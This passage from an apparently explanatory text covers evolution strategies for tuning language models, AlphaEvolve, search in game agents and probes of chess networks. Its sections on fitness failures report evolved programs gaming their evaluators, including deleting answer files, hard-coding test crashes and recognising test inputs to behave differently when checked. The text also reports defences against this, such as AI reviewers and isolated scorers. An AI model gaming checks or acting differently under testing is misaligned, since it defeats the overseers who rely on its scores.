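Ignoring the timing wastes information, but it can also reduce noise. A policy-gradient method explores by making a random choice at every step, and the variance of its gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, as Salimans and colleagues show. ES makes its random choice once, when it changes the parameters, so its variance doesn't grow this way. Salimans and colleagues expect ES to do well when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available. When they varied how often an agent could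 act in Pong, ES learned about equally fast each time.

Selection by rank can even change which behaviour wins. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, B gives 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and each candidate gets a single try. B's average reward is 1.2, so a policy gradient would favour it. But in a tournament between two candidates, A beats B 60% of the time, so A spreads.

Strict truncation can do the opposite. Suppose B gets its high score with probability only 0.2, which makes it worse than A on average, and the algorithm keeps the top tenth of a population that is half B. The top tenth then consists entirely of lucky B candidates, and B takes over the population. Averaging each candidate's fitness over enough tries removes both effects. Ranking candidates on a single noisy score changes the objective, perhaps without the builder realising it.

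Neither reward nor fitness needs to be represented in the finished agent. A network that evolved to walk far has weights that make it walk, but it may contain nothing that measures distance. Some artificial life experiments have no fitness function. Their programs compete for computing time to copy themselves, and "fitness" describes which ones leave more copies. The comparison with reward works best when a designer writes the fitness function, as an animal breeder chooses which traits to breed for.

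### Tuning language models with evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Until then, most researchers had assumed that ES couldn't train a network with billions of parameters, because there are too many directions to try. They used a population of only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

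ES did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models they tried. Results in two later papers were more mixed. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two of the same models, and Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer one. The table compares ES and GRPO, a common form of the training on checked answers described earlier, on Countdown.

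| Source | Model | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 74.5% | 78.6% |

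On both models that the two papers tested, Abdi and colleagues got far better results with GRPO than Qiu and colleagues had, while ES results improved much less or not at all. This suggests that much of ES's original advantage probably came from weak GRPO runs, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings. It is still surprising that a method as simple as ES comes close to GRPO.

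ES also changes the model far more than GRPO does. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates for each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that an older ability kept getting worse after the model had stopped improving on the new task.

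The explanation from Hoy and colleagues is a random walk. Most changes to a large model's parameters hardly affect the task, so nothing corrects the random steps in those directions and they accumulate. The expected distance from the original model is

α √(dT / N)

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of updates and N the population. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and a population of 30, this gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87 and 173, so nearly all of the movement was drift. The GRPO model had moved by 1.0 and 1.8. The formula also suggests a remedy, since a larger population or fewer updates would reduce the drift.

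The smoothing in ES may have benefits too. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, but ES did not. They suggest that ES finds such tricks less often because a trick has to work for many slightly different models. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task and one model.

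*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that those trained with ES were more likely than those trained with reinforcement learning to solve a problem at least once in several tries. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Scoring a whole candidate is also convenient when the score depends on several outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES because the score compares a model's answer to a question with its separate judgement of whether it knows the answer.

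The method is also getting faster. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each random change from much smaller matrices and makes training with large populations about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, proved that EGGROLL gives the exact gradient on average for quadratic functions, like the one in the worked example. Their version tests each random change once instead of in opposite pairs. Given equal time, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse.

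### High fitness without the intended result

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their designers. In many of them, the fitness function was at fault. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and measured fitness as average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

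Another researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and first measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the lowest block rose from the ground. This ruled out the towers but produced something he hadn't anticipated, a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

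GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scored candidates by the number of tests they passed. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list. Another project scored candidates by how closely their output matched files of correct answers. After one candidate deleted the files, every candidate got a perfect score.

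In other cases the simulator was wrong. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which gained them speed because of errors in the simulated physics. An algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place, because the physicists' energy formula didn't rule this out. These cases resemble the Doom controllers that exploited a learned model. A correct fitness function doesn't help if candidates are scored in a simulation that allows impossible things.

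In an experiment by Charles Ofria, selection produced something like deception in very simple programs. Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system tested the new program separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so that a program using it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The programs did not need to represent the test's purpose or plan to defeat it.

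Lehman and colleagues chose the most interesting cases from 90 submissions, so their collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The failures also occur outside evolution. Many of the 26 cases in a sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, come from reinforcement learning and language models.

### Searching for novelty

Even a fitness function that correctly measures closeness to the goal can lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that for some problems it is better to ignore the objective and select candidates whose behaviour is new. Their novelty search replaces fitness with the average distance to the k most similar behaviours found so far:

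ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, yᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour and each yᵢ is one of its nearest neighbours, either in the current population or in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.

The main test evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. The ordinary fitness function measured how close to the goal the robot finished. Novelty search instead favoured robots that finished where few others had. In the hard maze, some dead ends lie close to the goal, and the correct route first leads away from it.

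| Maze | Runs solved by fitness | Runs solved by novelty | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as selecting for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also evolved better two-legged walkers. They covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for those evolved for distance, and the best covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8.

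These results are strong evidence against using distance to the goal as a guide, but not against having a goal. The goal in the maze was to reach the end, and closeness to the end was a misleading hint, like the image comparison that couldn't guide Mario past an obstacle. A fitness of 1 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise wouldn't have misled the search, but until a robot reached the end, it would have been no better than random selection.

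Novelty search also depends on the designer's choice of what counts as different behaviour. Finishing position was a good choice in a closed maze, because a robot that keeps finishing in new places must eventually reach the goal. With the outer walls removed, robots could find endless new places outside, and the method nearly always failed. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. So the designer still needs to know something about the problem, but not the route.

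### AlphaEvolve

Random mutations to computer code usually break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose the changes instead. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

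1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with some other programs for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model suggests edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The system stores the new program and its scores in the database.

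The database selects programs for fitness while keeping some of the variety that novelty search aims for. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can maintain separate populations, called islands, or use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each group.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has since announced that it is generally available to cloud customers.

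AlphaEvolve uses an evolutionary algorithm, but it behaves more like a planner than a training method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language model's weights stay fixed throughout the search. The evaluator is the objective, and the system runs programs instead of predicting what they would do. If the user changes the evaluator and rescores the database, the next round of selection follows the new objective, whereas a trained policy would need retraining.

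Several groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open source, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let the language model run its own experiments on a program between evaluations. On both of their design tasks, this system found better programs than the same system without experiments, and those programs also did better on new cases.

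It is less clear how much evolution contributes. A simpler method is to ask the language model for many independent programs and keep the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that this can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. Evolutionary search needs longer prompts because they contain earlier programs, so comparing methods only by the number of programs makes it look more efficient than it is. It therefore makes sense to try independent sampling first.

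### When the evaluator is wrong

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that a program can score, and it finds gaps in the scoring much as older evolutionary algorithms did. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for a program that decides which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. One evolved program won by keeping everything, because the evaluator never checked that the list of items to keep was short enough.

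*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar failure in evolving the software that surrounds a coding model. On a combined measure of working code and security over 30 tasks, one variant scored 100 and the original 46.7, but the variant had exploited the scoring. Other runs repeatedly produced variants that hard-coded the typical crashes of those tasks.

Selection makes such flaws worse, because a program that cheats becomes a parent. Suppose 19 honest programs score 1 each and a cheating program scores 20. Under selection in proportion to fitness, the cheating program supplies 51% of the next generation's parents. Selection by rank slows its spread by cutting this to about 10%, which is still nearly twice an equal share. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second AI agent to read each program that passes evaluation, and bars programs suspected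 of cheating from becoming parents.

It also helps to prevent candidates from changing how they are scored. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, keeps its evaluator outside the evolving code and recomputes every score from the program's output. *Harmony Harness* restores the scoring files before each evaluation, so a candidate can't benefit from editing them. Neither precaution helps if the user left out a constraint. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated at the start.

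Testing the winner on new tasks will catch a program that has memorised the old ones. The gains may also only shrink, as they did in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design detectors that read a language model's internal activity. But new tasks don't help if the final test has the same gap as the evaluator. If the final test also lacked a check on length, the program that kept everything in memory would have won it too.

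## Measuring what each part contributes

To measure what an agent's objective, model or planner contributes, a builder can replace that part, keep the other two the same, and compare the results. The table of SAI's settings shows this comparison for the objective, since the penalties changed while the networks stayed the same. For the model, He and colleagues gave MuZero's search the true rules. The simplest way to test the planner is to remove it, so that the agent plays whichever move its policy network rates highest.

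In agents like AlphaZero, the network learns from the results of searches, so the effect of removing the search depends on when the builder removes it. If the builder removes it after training, the network keeps everything it learned from those results. An agent that never searched during training had no search results to learn from.

### Search in training and search in use

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in MuZero, which searches with a learned model. MuZero uses search to produce the action probabilities that the policy network learns to match, to choose actions during training, and to choose the finished agent's actions. The researchers trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes. When a version didn't use search to choose actions, it sampled them from the policy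 network.

The experiments used eight tasks. Three were simulated physics tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small imitation of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

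A minimal version looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets and never searched to choose an action. Its median score was 46.7%. The table shows the results of adding deeper search during training while still leaving it out of the finished agent.

| Task | Search for training actions only | Search for learning targets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7% | −0.1% | 32.6% |
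| 9×9 Go | 34.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 86.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7% | 46.0% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 75.7% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 104.9% | 67.6% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 109.4% | 91.9% | 100.3% |
| Median | 66.7% | 68.5% | 90.3% |

Search during training raised the median from 46.7% to 90.3%. Search in the finished agent added the last 9.7 points, so most of the benefit of planning was already in the trained network.

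Some losses were much larger than the median, though. When the finished MuZero agent played without search, its win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, fell from 72% to 40%. Its score in Acrobot fell by two thirds. Even in Sokoban, where the figure was 88.1%, the share of puzzles the agent failed to solve rose from 3% to 15%.

One reason search added so little elsewhere, He and colleagues suggest, is that the policy network may already have been close to the best possible policy. Hamrick and colleagues make the related point that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning. If so, the small gain from search is due more to the choice of tasks than to a weakness of planning.

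### Changing the search and the model

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the search. They limited its depth during training and then tested the policy network alone. Searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable play, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved results in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but worsened them in Minipacman. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth. Using too few worsened results in every task, and using too many did so in many tasks.

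Next, in the seven tasks other than Go, the researchers replaced the learned model in trained agents with the environment's own simulator. The median gain over the ordinary agent was only about 2 points, even with 625 simulations per action, which suggests that errors in the model were not the main obstacle. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but this probably overstates the benefit, because the simulator also contained information that isn't on the screen, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

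With the learned model, 625 simulations gave a median score 4.7 points below that of the ordinary agent, which used 50 or fewer in these tasks. This loss did not occur with the true simulator, so model errors limit how much search is worth doing.

The researchers then replaced the planner with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and picked the action with the highest value it found. Scores fell sharply with any amount of this search, even when it used the true simulator. Sokoban has about five actions, so five steps of the search try each action once and take the one whose result has the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the policy network without any search.

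The simulator was exact, so the error must have come from the learned values or from how the search used them. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the values were unreliable for actions the policy would rarely take. The policy network steers MCTS away from most of these actions, but breadth-first search tries them all, and taking the maximum then favours the action whose value is most overestimated.

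This also limits how far a perfect model can help in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the true simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on mazes of the new kind. The simulator reproduced the new mazes exactly, but the policy and values that guided the search had been learned on the old ones.

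### Chess networks without search

The contribution of search looks very different in chess. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The table gives the Elo ratings.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
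| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero with search was rated 693 Elo points higher than its policy network alone, so the policy network would score about 2% against the full program. For Leela, the difference was 566 points, which corresponds to a score of about 4%.

The program in the middle column still plans one move ahead. It uses the rules to make each legal move, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the best. Much the same procedure failed in Sokoban, but in chess it did better than the policy network. The chess values were apparently reliable enough even for moves the program would seldom play, so the failure of breadth-first search in MuZero doesn't show that choosing moves by value fails in general.

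Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to see how well a network could play chess if it learned from another program's search instead of running its own. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores and had it play the move with the highest predicted score. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

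Against other programs, the network's rating was 2299, some 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost games while programs play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The network also had some help from search in finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so in a won position it could keep switching between different ways of winning and never finish. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers therefore checked them with Stockfish, which uses search, and if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, they played Stockfish's top choice among them. This affects only positions that are already won, but finishing them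 is part of playing chess.

Ruoss and colleagues call the rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because the evidence comes from fast online games and nobody has tested such networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. "Master" seems the better label, especially given the gap of almost 600 points between the network's two ratings.

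Later networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. On a scale that fixes the earlier network at 2299, theirs reached 2374 just by playing its most probable move, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Using its value estimates to look one move ahead raised this to 2466.

The new network also added over 100 rating points to the full Leela program compared with an older network. Without search, it was 278 points ahead of a similar older one. A better network therefore helps in both cases, but apparently by less when search can correct some of the old network's mistakes. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Silver and colleagues note that strong chess programs draw so often that their ratings bunch together.

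Testing an AlphaZero-style network without search may understate what it could do on its own, because it was trained to match how often a search visited each move, with visits often spread over several moves, rather than to pick a single move. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by further training a network like Monroe's through self-play without search. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength barely changed. At least with this method, the mismatch between how the network is trained and how it is tested explains little of the gap between playing with and without search.

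In one comparison, a version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play. Choosing a version by its puzzle results would therefore have meant choosing the weakest player.

### More search with the same network

A more gradual test keeps the network and rules fixed and varies only the amount of search. Braun (2026) did this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, using a small network trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The network played against versions of Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed number of positions per move, and those versions define the scale for the ratings below.

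| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from 100 games against the best-matched opponent and is only approximate. At 100 searches, for example, games against another opponent gave a rating of 2,328. But the first hundred searches clearly matter most, and even the last tenfold increase would let the program score nearly 70% against a version of itself that does a tenth of the search.

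Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero also kept improving with more thinking time, and gained more from it than Stockfish or the shogi program Elmo did. These results are compatible with the small effect of search in Hamrick's running cheetah task, because a slightly clumsy step barely slows the cheetah, while a single bad move in chess can lose the game against a strong opponent.

These ratings only compare programs with one another. Measuring how far a program is from perfect play requires positions with known answers. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses Go endgames in which most of the board is settled and the rest divides into separate areas. An exact solver can work through each area and prove which moves win. In the 22 hardest original puzzles, White can win by half a point but often has only one or two correct moves.

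KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58.2% of these puzzles without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. A much weaker network improved only from 40% to 43.6%. So even a short search helped the stronger network more, perhaps because the weaker one directed the search to the wrong moves. With only 22 puzzles, one more correct answer adds 4.5 points, so the exact sizes of these gains aren't reliable.

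Husna and Müller then raised the number of visits in steps to 102,400. The weak network kept improving, reaching about 60%, while the strong one improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. It gave both moves similarly high chances of success, so even with the extra visits it had no reliable basis for choosing between them.

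KataGo with 500 visits also played full endgames against the solver from positions it could win. It kept the win in 90.8% of games from the main set. It used the exact rules and searched fairly long for such small problems, so most of the remaining mistakes probably come from its evaluation. More search exposes some evaluation errors but can reinforce others.

### Newer tests in control and board games

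Go and Acrobot were exceptions in Hamrick's results, but later work found other control tasks where planning while acting matters. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) examined TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a model, a policy and a value function, and plans by comparing many sampled sequences of actions. It found that in movement tasks with many joints, much of the agent's performance came from planning while it acted. The policy network had learned from the planner's good actions but still couldn't match them.

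The gap between the planner and the policy network also harms the planner. TD-MPC2's value function estimates what the policy network would earn, and the planner uses that estimate for everything beyond the end of its plan. If the policy is weak, the estimates are wrong for the better behaviour the planner could achieve. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces a persistent overestimation of values to the same mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the policy that learns from them.

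But removing the planner from training made the results worse. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 trained without the planner assigned every episode nearly the same value, which was much too low. Its training had apparently never included the actions that lead to high returns. Training with the planner partly corrected this. These results support Hamrick's finding that planning helps an agent collect useful experience, but they limit the idea that a trained agent can usually do without planning.

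*When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment to measure how much of a planner's help passes into the network. The experiment used 9×9 gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and full-size Go. A set of simple tactical rules made the search consider certain moves immediately, such as blocking a line that was about to win. The researchers switched these rules on or off separately in training and in testing, then measured how often the program made a necessary defensive move.

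| Rules in training | Rules in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Off | On | 100% | 99.4% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

An ordinary ablation compares only the top and bottom rows. In Go, that comparison would attribute 99 percentage points to the rules, without showing that about two thirds of this effect disappears when the rules are absent from the test. The near-perfect scores are expected, because the rules nearly specify the right moves. The second row is more interesting because the network has kept some of the behaviour.

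Adding up the parts' separate contributions can give a misleading total. In Go, using the rules only in training adds 33 points and using them only in testing adds 99, for a total of 132, which is more than the whole scale. The two gains overlap because a program that already defends correctly benefits less from a rule that makes it defend. Similarly, the percentage of an agent's skill attributed to search depends on what else the agent has when search is added or removed.

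Training with the rules improved the network's defence by 17.3 points on familiar kinds of pattern but by only 1.3 points on new kinds. A network tested only on familiar positions can therefore seem as if it no longer needs its planner, even if it still needs it on unfamiliar ones.

Replacing a part with a perfect one, unlike removing it, can show how much a better version would help. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) did this for the scoring of plans. At each of 64 decisions, a model proposed 16 action sequences, and the researchers carried out every one to see whether it succeeded.

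Picking one of the 16 proposed sequences at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and picking the one with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing with knowledge of the outcomes succeeded 59.4% of the time, so perfect scoring would have gained about 8 percentage points over the learned value, or less if some of the successes were lucky. In the remaining 41% of decisions, none of the 16 sequences succeeded, so better scoring alone couldn't have helped.

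### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

All these tests require access to the agent's parts. Someone who can only watch the agent act has a harder problem, as with the agent that could have chosen A over B for any of three reasons. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward from behaviour. They assumed that the agent acts optimally, which removes any doubt about the planner, but the reward was still ambiguous. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, they added a sensible rule that doesn't come from the behaviour itself, preferring rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

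Without the assumption of optimal action, the ambiguity is worse. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with any objective if the observer is free to choose the planner. Consider three chess programs that make the same move in every position:

- One scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and looks for the highest score.
- One scores a win as −1 and a loss as +1, and looks for the lowest score.
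- One gives every result the same score and has a planner that ignores scores and follows a fixed table of moves.

A program that maximises a score and one that minimises the negative of that score always rank moves in the same order, so testing them on more games, new positions or new rules can't tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its objective. An observer can always describe the agent as a perfect planner whose objective is to do exactly what it does. That description is hardly more complicated than the behaviour itself, and it rules out mistakes by definition. A more natural account of a human player, who wants to win but overlooks things, has to specify both the goal and the typical oversights, so it may well be longer. To prefer it, the observer needs some assumption about what people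 want or how they go wrong.

People make such assumptions all the time, often reasonably. A player who studies openings for years and is upset after losing probably wants to win. The proof shows only that the evidence has to include something besides the choices themselves. For a program, that can be how it is built. If a builder gives the maximising and minimising programs the same objective, with a win at +1, one plays to win and the other to lose. This change distinguishes the programs, which no number of games with their original objectives could do.

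### Finding the faulty part

To find a fault in an agent, it usually makes sense to start by replacing the suspected part with a better one rather than removing it. If the replacement fixes the mistake while everything else stays the same, that part was probably the cause. When removing a part makes the agent worse, this shows only that the agent was using it.

When one part is replaced, the other parts may not suit the replacement. Breadth-first search failed with a perfect simulator because MuZero's value estimates had never had to be accurate for every action. Changing the objective causes the same problem, since a value network trained on the old objective will keep giving the old estimates. The builder therefore has to retrain whatever learned from the part that changed, or the test may wrongly rule out a part as the cause of a failure.

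Two faults can also hide each other. If the model and the evaluation both overrate a plan, the system might still choose it after either one is corrected. When no single replacement helps, pairs of replacements are worth trying.

The table covers the three parts and two faults that come from learning, a wrong evaluation and a wrong goal.

| Fault | Visible symptom | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
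| Objective | The agent achieves the outcome it predicted, with a high score, but the outcome isn't what people wanted. | Keep the model and planner, correct the objective, and retrain any network that learned from the old one. The unwanted behaviour should stop. |
| Model | Plans do well in prediction and badly in reality, especially unusual plans. | Run the same planner and evaluation with the true rules or an accurate simulator. The choice should improve. |
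| Planner | The agent overlooks a good action, although its model and evaluation rate the result highly when someone enters that action by hand. | Keep the model and evaluation, and search longer or, in a small problem, search everything. The agent should find the action. |
| Learned evaluation | The agent is confident in positions that it goes on to lose, and longer search helps little or makes the choice worse. | Keep the search and rules, and replace the estimates with exact results from a solver or an endgame table. The choice should improve. |
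| Learned goal | The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that used to accompany its reward. | Separate the two goals, as by moving the coin in CoinRun, and give the original reward to a planner with the true rules. The planner should pursue the rewarded goal while the trained policy pursues the other. |

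## Testing whether a network plans internally

A chess network can beat most human players without any search program. It may do this by recognising patterns, or it may work out some future moves internally before giving its output. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by removing or replacing whole parts of the system, because such tests treat the network as a single part. They have to look at its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as they process a position.

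### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues found chess concepts in AlphaZero's network using linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. A linear probe can also choose between options, such as the directions in which a box might leave a square, by computing a weighted sum for each and picking the highest. If a linear probe predicts well in positions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

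A more complicated probe might work out the answer itself. This is a concern with the best-known example, Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its makers trained it only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes recovered the whole board from its activations, but they were nonlinear, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes failed on a version of Othello-GPT with random weights, so the original probes' success depended on something the network had learned. Another check is to train a probe on the raw input and see how much worse it does.

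Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Ablation sets some activations to zero. Activation patching replaces them with activations from a run on a slightly different input. Steering adds a chosen vector, often one that a probe has learned. When researchers edited the board represented in Othello-GPT's activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

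A large enough change can disrupt any network, so researchers compare its effect with the effects of similar changes elsewhere. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in a chess model, applied six increasingly severe interventions to the same activations because relying on only one could be misleading.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied these tools to Leela Chess Zero's policy network, running it without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square. It had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela program.

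Many chess positions need no calculation, so the researchers looked for puzzles where it was likely to help. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

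In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move. Damaging that information should make the network less likely to choose the knight move.

The researchers first tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that made the winning move bad in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network's choice. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position into a run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the first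 move's landing square naturally matter too. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Next, they traced how information about the third move reaches the first. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which gives a weight to every pair of squares. One head in Leela often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

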